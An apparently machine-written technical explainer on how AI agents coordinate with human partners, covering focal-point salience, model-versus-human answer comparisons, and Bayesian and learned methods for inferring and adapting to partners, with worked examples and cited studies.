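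The agent can learn $q$ and $r$ as it would learn any other prior over partners. Suppose it starts with a count of 1 for the first lever, 1 for the 0.9 lever and 1 for all the rest together. This already treats the first lever as special, since it gets as much weight as the other eight that pay 1. The agent then watches 20 people, of whom 4 pull the first lever, 11 pull the 0.9 lever and 5 pull something else. Its estimates become

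$$q = \frac{1 + 4}{3 + 20} \approx 0.22, \qquad r = \frac{1 + 11}{3 + 20} \approx 0.52$$

The first lever is now worth 0.22 on average and the 0.9 lever 0.47. For a single choice, only these averages matter, not the agent's confidence in them. People may choose differently when they believe their partner is a program, so the best data come from people observed while they think they are playing with the agent.

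### What language models find salient

Language models learn from human writing, so a designer might hope to get $q$ and $r$ from one without collecting any data. Ballestero and colleagues put their 12 questions to 16 models, and the models were much better than people at matching one another. Copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time and different models 53% of the time, compared with 31% for people. But they often agreed on something else:

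| Question | People's top answer | Share of people | Models' top answer | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car manufacturer | Ford | 47% | Toyota | 23% |
| City | New York | 50% | Paris | 23% |
| Letter | A | 73% | E | 6% |
| Month | November | 36% | January | 29% |
| Shape | Square | 49% | Circle | 23% |
| Disease | Cancer | 51% | Influenza | 5% |

The models' top answer differed from people's on 8 of the 12 questions. An agent that always gave the models' top answer would match a person about 31% of the time, which is no better than another person would do. An agent that always gave people's top answer would match about 49% of the time. The 49% is slightly inflated because the top answers come from the same 99 people used to score the agent, but the gap is large.

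Telling the models that their partner was a person barely changed how often copies of the same model agreed. The models may still have shifted towards human answers, since copies can agree equally often on a different answer.

Aharon and colleagues gave the Bardsley questions to more than 20 models, asking each question 90 times with the options in three different orders. Their main comparison pools seven open-weight models. When told simply to pick, the models agreed with one another more than people did in both cities. When told to coordinate, they kept up with people in Amsterdam but fell behind in Nottingham. Some of the Nottingham questions show why:

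| Options | What people chose with a partner in mind | What models chose |
|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | Split between two answers |
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Usually the first option listed |
| Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing, a trophy | Money | Most often chocolate |
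| 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981, 2000 | Mostly 2000 | Often 1979, the only prime number |

The researchers ran two models at low, medium and high reasoning levels. More reasoning did not improve agreement and sometimes reduced it. The larger model often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option in the list, although the order was random. When asked to think about Nottingham, it often chose 1978 because the local football club won the league that year. The lack of improvement is unsurprising because the payoffs are all equal and further thought adds no information about what other people will choose, though it can turn up more reasons for an unusual answer.

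A prompt about culture did help. It told the model that it was from Nottingham and that its partner was a person from Nottingham. The models then chose Saturday night almost every time, and their agreement on that question rose to 4.74 out of 5. The prompt did not help with Florida. Part of the improvement may have come from telling the model that its partner was a person, because the standard prompt had described the partner as another language model.

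High agreement among models does not show that they agree with people. When a different prompt recommended the option least like the others, the models nearly always chose Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States. Their coordination score on that question was 2.86, almost the same as the human score of 2.88, but most of the people chose Florida.

A better test mixes the two sets of answers. Aharon and colleagues pooled people's answers with those of one model, GPT-oss-120B, and measured how much agreement changed. For coordinating in Nottingham it fell by 0.87, from about 2.18 to 1.31. If the mix was half and half, a quarter of the pairs were two people, a quarter were two answers from the model, and half were one of each:

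$$1.31 = \tfrac{1}{4}(2.18) + \tfrac{1}{4}M + \tfrac{1}{2}C$$

Here $M$ is the model's agreement with itself and $C$ is its agreement with people. $M$ is at least about 1, so $C$ is at most about 1.03, which means the model matched people no more often than random choice would have. The culture prompt reduced the loss from 0.87 to 0.49, while the prompt that led to Ontario increased it to 1.04.

Language models did better when the salient rule was spatial. In a game called the Bargaining Table, two players each decide who should get each of several discs on a board. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. The obvious rule is to give each disc to the nearer player. Using records of students' choices, Aharon and colleagues found that two people earned a combined 51 points across the games, while a person and GPT-oss-120B earned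 61. A program that always followed the nearest-player rule earned 66 or 76 with a person, depending on which side it played. If a designer knows what rule people use, programming it in may work better than asking a language model to find it.

Both studies mostly tested models that are now well behind the best ones, so current models may not make the same mistakes. Designers can easily repeat the test by asking a few dozen intended users and the current model the same questions and counting how often their answers match.

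### Building salience into trained agents

Agents trained by reinforcement learning usually have no information about what people find salient. A person who wants two apples from a shopkeeper who speaks another language will hold up two fingers, because the gesture resembles the message. But a standard network treats the available actions as numbered outputs, so an action that resembles its meaning has no advantage over one that doesn't. *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma et al., 2022) gave agents descriptions of their actions in the same terms as their observations, and used an attention-based network, which can compare the two directly. In a game where one player hints at a card and the other has to find it, these agents tended to learn hints that people could interpret. They also coordinated with real people without training on human data.

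A recent method creates a focal point during play. People who want to choose the same object often look at it and follow each other's gaze. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built a similar mechanism into a method called MATE. It adds three things to Other-Play:

1. At each step, the agent receives a map of where its partner's network was directing its attention one step earlier, translated into the agent's own relabelled view.
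2. During training, an object detector marks the objects that matter for the task, and the program adds up how much attention each agent gives to each object.
3. The agent pays a penalty in training unless it attends to the objects that its partner is about to attend to.

The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2T} \sum_{i} \sum_{t} \sum_{e} f^{\,j}_t(e)\, \log p^{\,i}_t(e)$$

where $T$ is the length of the game, $p^{\,i}_t(e)$ is the share of agent $i$'s attention on object $e$ at step $t$, and $f^{\,j}_t(e)$ is the weight on that object in the partner's upcoming focus. Objects that the partner will attend to sooner get more weight.

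Benintendi and colleagues first tested this in a game where two agents have to choose the same one of five cards. During training, the program shuffles the cards' colours and positions separately for each agent. The agents get seven steps to deliberate, then choose privately. In cross-play, agents trained with self-play, Other-Play or a large bonus for randomness, a simple method that works well in Hanabi, matched only one time in five, the rate expected by chance. Removing arbitrary conventions can't help here, because the five cards are equally good and something still has to single one out. MATE agents matched 82% of the time, because one agent's attention drifted towards a card and the other's followed. When the researchers removed any part of the method, including Other-Play, the match rate in cross-play fell to chance.

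In a foraging game where two agents had to collect each apple together, MATE scored 0.45 in cross-play, compared with 0.23 for self-play. The gain in OvercookedV2 was less certain. MATE scored 132 in cross-play, and the best version of the randomness method scored 125 with a standard error of 14. Agents in OvercookedV2 could see the same part of the kitchen only about two-thirds of the time.

Benintendi and colleagues tested MATE only with AI partners, and the method can't work with people as it stands. The agent would need a substitute for the partner's attention map, such as eye tracking, and the person would need to see what the agent was attending to. The principle still seems likely to carry over, since people already use gaze this way.

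### When to use labels

An agent should use labels only if its partner sees the same ones and the designer has data on which labels people similar to the intended users favour. It should then choose the option with the highest payoff multiplied by the share of those people who favour it.

The main argument against using labels is that salience depends on the group and the occasion. Ford's lead over Toyota comes from a sample of Americans and may not hold in Japan. November was probably popular because the experiment took place in November, so an agent that relied on that figure in May would do badly. Separate priors for different groups would reduce this problem.

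Ignoring labels can waste a lot of information. An agent that picks one of the 26 letters at random will match a person's choice about 4% of the time, whereas one that always says A would have matched 73% of the Americans who were trying to coordinate.

The levers show how sure a designer needs to be. Pulling the first lever gains 0.13 with group A and loses 0.25 with group B, compared with pulling the 0.9 lever. If the probability that a new person comes from group A is $p$, the first lever is better when

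$$0.13\,p > 0.25\,(1 - p)$$

which means that $p$ must be above about 0.66. If the same person stays for another round, their first choice is evidence about which group they belong to, and the agent should update $p$ before it chooses again.

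## Identifying the partner: explicit inference or learned adaptation

An agent's prior over partners only has to guide its first few moves. After that, the partner's behaviour is better evidence, and the designer has to decide how the agent will use it. The designer can list the types of partner the agent might meet, then have the agent update a probability for each type and act on those probabilities. Alternatively, the designer can train a network with memory on many partners and let it learn whatever adjustments earn the most reward, without specifying any types.

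### Three types and four actions

Suppose an agent in a kitchen expects three types of partner, who fetch onions, fetch dishes or stand still with these probabilities:

| | Fetches an onion | Fetches a dish | Stands still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Server | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| All-rounder | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The agent starts with equal probabilities and uses Bayes' rule to update them after each action. If the partner fetches two onions, a dish and another onion, the updated probabilities (the posterior) change like this:

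| Partner's action | Cook | Server | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Onion | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Onion | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Dish | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Onion | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.54 |

To act on this, the agent needs to know how many deliveries each plan would produce with each type:

| | Cook | Server | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over the dishes | 4 | 0 | 1 |
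| Take over the onions | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Do whichever job is missing | 3 | 3 | 3 |

After the first onion, the partner is probably a cook, but taking over the dishes would produce only 2.6 deliveries on average, compared with 3 for doing whichever job is missing. After the second onion, taking over the dishes is slightly better, at 3.08. Its average drops to 1.95 when the partner fetches a dish and rises only to 2.34 after the last onion. The agent should therefore take over the dishes after the second onion and go back to doing whichever job is missing once the partner fetches a dish. An agent that always assumed the most probable type would have taken over the dishes one action too early.

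### A partner who fits none of the types

Now suppose the partner alternates between fetching an onion and standing still. None of the three types behaves like this. Yet after eight actions the agent is 99% sure that its partner is a cook, because Bayes' rule compares the types only with one another, and the cook is the least bad fit. The agent takes over the dishes and ends up waiting beside a half-empty pot, when the partner needs help with the onions.

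More evidence only makes the agent more certain. Adding a fourth type that acts at random doesn't help either. A random partner would produce each observed action with probability 0.33, while a cook would produce them with a (geometric) average probability of 0.37, so the agent still favors the cook.

The agent needs a separate check on whether the partner type it rates most probable actually fits the partner's behaviour. A partner who really is a cook stands still in a fifth of their actions, and would stand still in at least 8 of 16 less than 1% of the time. If the check showed that the type didn't fit, the agent could go back to doing whichever job nobody is doing.

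A larger set of hypotheses is also more likely to include one that fits the partner. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, describe a partner by a list of capabilities the partner has or lacks, such as picking up plates. Twenty yes-or-no capabilities give about a million possible partners, and the agent doesn't need a policy trained for each. It samples some of these lists, simulates how the team would do the task under each, and keeps the ones that roughly reproduce what happened. In a simulated household, the agent inferred the partner's capabilities almost perfectly after five tasks, and it could use these estimates in tasks it had not seen.

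People's capabilities were harder to infer. In 225 recorded Overcooked games by 15 people, a single simulated plan often failed to match what someone with known capabilities did. Comparing each game with several different plans substantially improved the estimates. The analysis used only recordings, so it doesn't show whether people would coordinate better with an agent that makes these inferences.

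### From known teammates to inferred skills

Type-based inference has a long history in ad hoc teamwork. The best-known version is PLASTIC, which Samuel Barrett and colleagues developed in the 2010s. It keeps a library of models of past teammates, with a best response to each, and uses Bayes' rule to infer which model fits the current teammate. The agent must be able to observe the full state of the task and everything its teammates do.

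Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025), in *RecBayes*, removed both requirements. Their agent sees only a five-by-five window of a grid. They recorded its games with each known team, labelled every recording with the team, and trained a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from step to step, to predict the label. The agent then mixes its best responses using the predicted probabilities:

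$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_k P(k \mid h)\, \pi_k(a \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is what the agent has seen and done, and $\pi_k$ is its best response to team $k$. Mixing best responses can do worse than the best response to the mixture. In the kitchen example, an agent that chose its plan at random, with probabilities given by the final posterior, would average 2.68 deliveries, compared with 3 if it did whichever job was missing.

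RecBayes worked well when the agent only had to recognise the team's general strategy. It did much worse in some games where the agent had to work out which side each teammate approaches a target from, a convention that the researchers call the task. In the larger of two predator-prey games, agents that already knew the convention took 16 to 18 steps to catch the prey, while two versions of RecBayes took 59 and 79. The network eventually identified the right convention, and did so faster than it identified teams, so the delay probably came from acting while the convention was still uncertain. Ribeiro and colleagues designed the method only for teams that the agent already knows.

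A library with an entry for every past partner also becomes unwieldy. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* groups partners that score well with one another and trains one best response per group. A separate network for each group learns to predict the partner's next job, such as taking an onion from the pile, and a general network learns to do the same for partners of every kind. During play, the agent picks the group whose network makes predictions closest to the general network's.

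The first test was a signalling game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and Bob guesses the number. Bob learns the right answer after each of the 16 rounds, so he can work out Alice's code. With a small pool of training partners, a single agent trained as a best response to the whole pool did about as well as the selector. As the pool grew, the single agent stopped adapting and the selector outperformed it. In Overcooked, the selector matched or beat the single agent in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the agents could see only part of the kitchen. All the partners in both tests were simulated.

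Types need not be permanent traits. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, have an agent infer which skill its partner is using right now, such as washing plates. A language model chooses the agent's own skills, but a small Bayesian program does the inference:

$$b_t(\psi) \propto b_0(\psi) \prod_{l} \pi(a_l \mid \psi)$$

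Here $b_t(\psi)$ is the probability that the partner is using skill $\psi$, and the product is over the partner's recent actions $a_l$. The agent assumes the partner carries out each skill the same way the agent would. The starting probability $b_0(\psi)$ is proportional to one plus the number of times the partner has completed that skill in the current game.

If the agent is confident in its guess about the partner and the partner does something very unlikely under that guess, the agent stops what it is doing and gets a new plan from the language model. The researchers compared this Bayesian agent with ProAgent, a language-model agent that also guesses its partner's intentions but doesn't interrupt itself. In an open kitchen, the two agents guessed the partner's skill correctly 79% and 78% of the time. But in 41% of its decisions, ProAgent guessed correctly and still did something that didn't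 fit the guess, compared with 20% for the Bayesian agent.

### Leaving the inference to a network

A network with memory can do much of this without a list of types. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to adapt to partners in Overcooked. They made 36 partners with different hidden preferences, such as avoiding dishes or standing still, and trained a best response to each. Each training example has three parts:

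1. A record $C$ of five games between one partner and its best response.
2. A situation $s$, drawn from the whole dataset without regard to the partner.
3. The action $a$ that this partner's best response would take in $s$.

The network sees $C$ and $s$, gives a probability to each action, and pays a penalty of $-\log p(a \mid C, s)$. The average penalty is lowest when these probabilities match how often each action is correct given that record and situation. Since $s$ carries no information about the partner, the ideal output is

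$$p(a \mid C, s) = \sum_k P(k \mid C)\, \pi_k(a \mid s)$$

This is the same mixture that RecBayes computes. To produce it accurately, the network has to account for how likely each possible partner is, but it never outputs $P(k \mid C)$.

A network that learns from reward, as in population-based training, ends up with a slightly different policy. If training works perfectly, it takes the action with the highest reward, averaged over the partners it might be facing:

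$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_k P(k \mid h)\, Q_k(h, a)$$

$Q_k(h,a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ with partner $k$ if the agent plays as well as it can afterwards. In the ring kitchen, the best response to a known partner is to commit to a direction. When both directions are equally likely, a network that copies best responses will therefore commit at random with a stranger, while a network that learns from reward can learn that waiting earns more.

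The match with Bayesian averaging breaks down in several situations:

- The partner is unlike any in training. An explicit agent will at least respond as it would to some known type, but a network's output may not suit anyone.
- The agent's record looks unfamiliar. CooT trained on records of skilled best responses, but in use the record contains its own early mistakes.
- Training stops at a policy that suits everyone moderately well, as in the signalling game with a large pool.
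- The partner adapts to the agent. Most training partners are frozen, so the network never learns how its own behaviour changes theirs.

### How CooT and TALENTS did with people

With simulated partners, CooT averaged 69 points across five kitchens, compared with 56 for a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning with partners from the same source. CooT scored 57% of what the best response to each partner would have scored, and it needed about 15 games with a partner to reach its full performance. It had no advantage in the Coordination Ring kitchen, where it scored 38 and the recurrent network scored 41.

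Wang and colleagues then had 36 people play Coordination Ring, with eight consecutive games for each of four agents:

| | Average return | Adaptivity rating | People who ranked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 ± 9.5 | 3.1 | 18 |
| MEP | 53.0 ± 5.1 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Imitation of best responses | 51.0 ± 3.8 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Reward-trained network | 40.5 ± 5.2 | 2.2 | 5 |

Half of the participants preferred CooT, and nine described it as adapting to them, compared with three to five for each of the other agents. But its scoring lead over MEP (the population method that rewards unpredictability) is about as large as the uncertainty in its own score, and people rated the two almost equally adaptive. The reward-trained network did worst with people, although it had done best with simulated partners in this kitchen. None of the four agents explicitly inferred its partner's type.

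TALENTS combines learned types with explicit tracking. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, trained a network to compress a stretch of play into a few numbers that help to predict the partner's next action. They grouped these summaries into $K$ strategies and trained one agent that takes the strategy as an input. During play, the agent updates a weight for each strategy:

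$$w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, \frac{w_c\, p_c^{\,\eta}}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j^{\,\eta}} + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of the partner's latest action under strategy $c$. With $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, the update is Bayes' rule. A positive $\alpha$ keeps every strategy under consideration, so the agent can recover if the partner changes. When the researchers set $\alpha = 0$ and swapped partners halfway through a game, the agent stuck with its first conclusion and its score fell.

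Li and colleagues tested TALENTS with 119 people in a harder version of Overcooked, in which orders expire and food burns. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with a single best response to a population or with GAMMA, which trains an agent with partners that a learned model generates. People also rated TALENTS as more fluent and trustworthy than the single best response. But with simulated partners in a kitchen that forces a strict division of labour, TALENTS scored 28 and the single best response scored 70. Li and colleagues say that, with a truly new partner, the agent does no worse than the best response to the closest known strategy. That strategy may still differ too much from the partner's for the two to coordinate well, as the partner who kept stopping shows.

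### Comparing the two designs

| | Explicit types | Network with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | A model of each type and a response to it | Many games with many partners, and sometimes a best response to each |
| Speed | Can change after every action | Can change after every action if the memory covers the current game; CooT adapts mostly between games |
| Partners outside the training set | Treats them as the nearest type, often with too much confidence | Hard to predict |
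| Inspectability | The designer can read the probabilities | The designer has to test how behaviour changes with the partner |
| Computing cost | Grows with the number of types | Heavy training, then one network to run |

Direct comparisons give conflicting results. When Wang and colleagues tested their own version of PLASTIC in Coordination Ring, it scored 19 and CooT scored 38. But ordinary population-trained agents scored about 40 there, so this is mostly evidence against choosing from a fixed set of responses to individual partners. Responses trained on a whole group of partners may be more robust, which would explain why the selector in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation* did better. Wang and colleagues also tested PACE, which averaged 36 across the five kitchens, while the reward-trained network that didn't have to identify its partner averaged 56.

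Goel and colleagues compared their Bayesian language-model agent with two trained agents, TALENTS and GAMMA. At least one of the trained agents beat the Bayesian agent in seven of nine settings, which they attribute mainly to weaknesses in the language model's planning. None of the studies with people described here compared CooT with an agent that tracks explicit types, so they don't show which design people coordinate with better.

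Computing time probably won't determine the choice between explicit inference and learned adaptation. CooT takes about 19 hours to train for one kitchen, not counting the time needed to produce the partners and their best responses, but only 2.4 milliseconds to choose an action. On different hardware, the strategy selector needs one or two hours for each group's best response and another one to three for its predictors. For a language-model agent, each new plan takes a lot of computation. In one setting, the Bayesian agent interrupted itself twice per game and earned about the same reward as an agent that replanned at regular intervals, which interrupted itself 43 times.

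Explicit types seem the better choice for short encounters with partners whose habits the designer can list, as long as the agent checks how well the types fit the partner. A network with memory makes more sense when habits are hard to list and the same person will stay for many games.

### What the partner is like, and what to do about it

CHAI, the cognitive model of convention, first infers how a partner uses words and then chooses what to say. An agent could separate these steps in the same way, with one part modeling the partner and another choosing actions.

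Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, tested this in a kitchen where the agent often loses sight of its partner. A separate belief network learns to predict where the partner is and what it will do next, and passes its estimate to the network that acts. Rewards train only the acting network, so the belief network's estimates can't drift toward whatever earns points. With the same method of generating training partners, adding the belief network raised the score from 182 to 249. Blanking out its estimate during play hurt performance most with partners who were most often out of sight. The full system also scored highest in a study with 66 people, though its rivals also generated their training partners differently.

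Explicit structure can help, but the success of CooT shows that an agent doesn't need a separate module or a list of partner types. CooT's training data already separate identifying the partner from finding a good response. Reinforcement learning finds a response to each partner before the transformer is trained, so the transformer only has to learn which response fits the interaction record. A network that learns everything from reward has to solve both problems at once, and may end up treating every partner alike.

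An agent's estimate of its partner helps only if it changes what the agent does. In one group of tests by Goel and colleagues, an agent with no belief about its partner scored 1,080. The score was 1,190 when the language model was told what the partner was probably doing, 1,405 when the agent used the belief only to decide when to interrupt, and 1,533 with both. Scores varied by more than 400 between runs, and the pattern did not hold in every setting, so these figures are only suggestive.

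Unlike CHAI, agents of both designs usually start over with each new person. CooT starts with an empty record, TALENTS starts with equal weights, and the Bayesian language-model agent resets its counts every game. The capability estimates in Tisnikar and colleagues' work carry over between tasks, but only with the same partner.

An agent with explicit types can easily be made to learn from one person to the next. Suppose the kitchen agent has met ten people and identified six cooks, one server and three all-rounders. Adding one to each count gives starting probabilities of 7/13, 2/13 and 4/13 for the next person. After a single onion, the probability of a cook is 0.71 instead of 0.56, and taking over the dishes is already worth 3.1 deliveries, so the agent can take them over one action sooner. If the agent was unsure of an earlier person's type, it can add the probability of each type to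 the counts instead of a whole number. For a network like CooT, Wang and colleagues suggest filling the empty record with games from similar partners, which would require a way to guess who is similar before play begins.

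## Setting how fast the agent adapts

Suppose a task has two conventions, A and B, and people follow A 80% of the time on average. A new partner's first choice is B. This person may usually follow A and have made an exception, or may always follow B. The agent should adapt quickly enough to avoid repeated failures with someone who always follows B, but not so quickly that it mistakes one exception for a partner's usual choice. The right speed depends on how much partners differ from one another and how consistent each of them is.

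### Two observations or thirteen

Suppose each partner has a fixed rate of choosing A, and these rates follow a Beta distribution with mean 0.8 and concentration $c$. After $n_A$ choices of A and $n_B$ choices of B, the chance that the same partner chooses A next is

$$\frac{0.8\,c + n_A}{c + n_A + n_B}$$

The prior therefore carries as much weight as $c$ observations. If the partner keeps choosing B, the chance of A falls below one half once $n_B$ exceeds $0.6\,c$. That takes 2 observations at concentration 2 and 13 at concentration 20:

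| Choices of B in a row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of A, concentration 2 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Chance of A, concentration 20 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The rates vary across partners with a variance of $0.16/(c+1)$, while the choices of a single partner have an average variance of $0.16\,c/(c+1)$. The concentration $c$ equals the variance within partners divided by the variance between them, so a designer can find the right speed of adaptation by measuring both variances in the population.

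If 80% of partners always choose A and the other 20% always choose B, the concentration is 0, and one observation shows the agent which kind of partner it has. If every partner chooses A 80% of the time, the concentration is infinite, and the agent should never adapt. Between these extremes, about 13% of partners choose B more often than A at concentration 2, but only about one in 450 does at concentration 20.

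### Measuring the concentration

To estimate the concentration, the designer needs several choices from each of many partners. With only one choice from each of a million people, the designer could estimate the average precisely but could not distinguish the two extremes, because both produce 80% A.

Suppose the designer records $n$ choices from each partner and calculates each partner's share of A. If everyone had the same rate $m$, chance alone would give these shares a variance of $m(1-m)/n$. Let $D$ be the observed variance divided by this figure. Then

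$$c = \frac{n - D}{D - 1}$$

With ten choices each and a mean of 0.8, chance alone gives a variance of 0.016. An observed variance of 0.064 is four times as large, so $D$ is 4 and the concentration is 2. A variance of 0.04 gives a concentration of 5, and 0.023 gives about 20. The estimate becomes unstable as $D$ approaches 1, but errors matter less there because the agent should barely adapt in a short encounter.

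If some partners made more choices than others, the designer can instead look for the $m$ and $c$ that maximise

$$\prod_k \frac{\mathrm{B}(mc + a_k,\; (1-m)c + b_k)}{\mathrm{B}(mc,\; (1-m)c)}$$

where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are partner $k$'s choices of A and B, and $\mathrm{B}$ is the beta function, which most statistics software includes. The data should come from early rounds. Once a pair has settled on a convention, both people look more consistent than they were as strangers, which makes the estimate too low.

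### What a wrong setting costs

Suppose an agent plays ten rounds with each partner and earns 1 whenever their choices match. It sees the partner's choice after every round and always picks the option it thinks more likely. Its average score depends on the concentration it assumes and the true one:

| | Agent assumes 2 | Agent assumes 20 |
|---|---|---|
| True concentration 2 | 8.23 | 8.00 |
| True concentration 20 | 7.92 | 8.00 |

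The agent that assumes 20 scores 8.00 either way, because it can't switch from A within ten rounds. The averages are close because most people in both populations follow A. But with a partner who always chooses B, the agent that assumes 20 would fail 13 times before switching, while one that assumes 2 would fail only twice.

Assuming too low a concentration does less harm than assuming too high a one. When the true concentration is 20, one partner in 21 starts with two choices of B. An agent that assumes 2 then switches to B, although the partner still has a 73% chance of choosing A next. The agent switches back after a single A. In this game, assuming 2 is the better choice if the designer thinks there is more than about a one in four chance that 2 is the true value. This calculation ignores any confusion that the agent's switches cause the partner. If they do confuse the partner, the designer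 should want a higher probability than that before assuming 2.

### How people adjust to variable speakers

People seem to adapt faster where they expect others to vary. In speech, for example, talkers pronounce the same consonant differently, and listeners who hear someone produce an ambiguous sound in place of a "b" soon shift the boundary of what they hear as a "b". Dave Kleinschmidt and Florian Jaeger (2015) model this as Bayesian updating, in which the strength of the prior reflects how much talkers differ. Adult listeners have heard an enormous number of b's, yet a short exposure to one talker can still move the boundary. Similarly, an agent's concentration shouldn't increase just because it was trained on more data.

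In a study of words for uncertainty by Sebastian Schuster and Judith Degen (2020), people watched a speaker describe the chance of getting a gumball of a certain colour from a machine. Some heard a confident speaker, who said "probably" when the chance was about 60%, and others heard a cautious one, who said "might". Listeners came to expect the usage they had heard. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) reports that, in model comparisons, the best explanation for this kind of adaptation was that listeners updated both what the speaker's words meant and which words the speaker preferred. These could easily have different concentrations, since people may differ a lot in how often they say "might" but much less in what they mean by it.

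People seem to give recent events more weight than old ones when they form a new convention. *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015) describes an experiment in which people tried to agree on a name with a succession of anonymous partners. A simple model based on the names each person had heard and which names had succeeded could have produced 95% of their answers. Recent successes influenced them more than their full history of play did. Because they could not tell partners apart, this result applies to adapting to a group. Memory of a particular partner may fade at a different rate.

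### Letting old evidence fade

The calculations so far assume that each partner's rate is fixed. If it changes, the agent is slow to detect the change, because its oldest observation counts as much as its latest. *Learning and forgetting using reinforced Bayesian change detection* calculates the delay for a learner that starts out neutral. After $v$ outcomes of one kind and $u$ of the other, the learner needs $v - u + 1$ more of the rarer kind before it expects that kind. In the example with two conventions, suppose a partner follows A for 20 rounds and then switches permanently to B. At concentration 2, the agent would need to see 22 choices of B before it expected B.

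The usual remedy is to shrink the weight of past observations each time a new one arrives. With a decay of 0.8, the latest observation has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.8, and the one before that 0.64. An observation loses about half its weight after three more arrive, and the total weight of all the evidence never exceeds that of $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ new observations. The agent then needs 5 choices of B instead of 22.

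If the concentration is too high for the decay, this ceiling prevents the agent from ever changing its mind. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) derives the ceiling for simulated agents that exchange opinions. With decay, an agent's total count levels off at the strength of its prior plus a fixed amount. At concentration 20, a partner would need to contribute more than 12 observations' worth of evidence to change the agent's mind, but a decay of 0.8 caps that evidence at 5. Even if the partner always chose B, the agent would still give A a probability of at least 0.64. A designer who wants a concentration of 20 therefore needs a decay above about 0.92.

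Hawkins and colleagues use a decay of 0.8 in CHAI's simulations of pairs. Their preprint gives the likelihood of the record with partner $k$ as

$$P(D_k \mid \phi_k) = \prod_{\tau=0}^{T} \beta^{\tau}\, P(d_{T-\tau} \mid \phi_k)$$

where $\phi_k$ is the partner's lexicon, $d_{T-\tau}$ is what happened $\tau$ trials before the latest one, and $\beta$ is the decay. Taken literally, the decay does nothing. The factors $\beta^\tau$ are the same for every lexicon, so they cancel when the agent rescales its probabilities to add up to 1. The simulations do behave differently at different values of $\beta$, so the code presumably applies it in some other way. To make old evidence fade, the decay has to weight the logarithm of each likelihood:

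$$\log P(D_k \mid \phi_k) = \sum_{\tau=0}^{T} \beta^{\tau} \log P(d_{T-\tau} \mid \phi_k)$$

For a partner who chooses between A and B, this means shrinking the counts $n_A$ and $n_B$ without changing the prior. *The Effect of Reward Magnitude on Different Types of Exploration in Human Reinforcement Learning* fitted a model with counts of this kind to people's choices between options that sometimes paid off.

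Another common method raises the agent's whole belief to a power below 1 before each update. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) uses it to study how language models adapt when a die changes its bias halfway through a sequence. This weakens the prior as well as the old evidence. With a power of 0.8, the prior has 11% of its original weight after ten observations, so an agent would soon forget what it had learned about people in general. It should instead fall back on those general expectations when its evidence about one partner becomes outdated.

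Nassar, Brennan and colleagues (2022), in *BAM*, point out that steady fading does badly when earlier situations return. A cook may follow one convention when the kitchen is busy and another when it is quiet, and an agent whose memory of the busy periods has faded must relearn that convention each time. Their alternative lets the agent choose which past observations to use. Fading also treats every change as gradual. *Confidence resets reveal hierarchical adaptive learning in humans* reports that people's confidence resets, which suggests that they track whether the situation itself has changed.

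### When both sides adapt

Partners most often change because they are adapting to the agent. Suppose two players keep choosing between two equally good restaurants, and they have just gone to different ones. If both switch to match the other, they miss each other again, and they will keep doing so as long as both react at once. If each switches 90% of the time, they have only an 18% chance of meeting next time. The chance rises to 50% if each switches half the time, and to 100% if one always switches and the other never does.

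More generally, if the person switches with probability $a$ and the agent with probability $s$, they meet next time with probability

$$s(1-a) + a(1-s)$$

The agent should always switch if the person switches less than half the time, and never switch if the person switches more than half the time.

CHAI agents have the same problem, because after a misunderstanding each may move towards the other's usage. Forgetting helps them recover. In the simulations by Hawkins and colleagues, pairs that never forgot improved quickly but levelled off short of perfect accuracy, because their beliefs still had to account for early errors. When memory faded too fast, the latest trial could outweigh all the earlier ones, and the pair struggled to build up a shared history. The decay of 0.8 lies between these extremes and works for pairs in which both sides learn in the same way. Hawkins and colleagues note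 that in some settings one side may do more of the adapting, for instance because of differences in status or ability.

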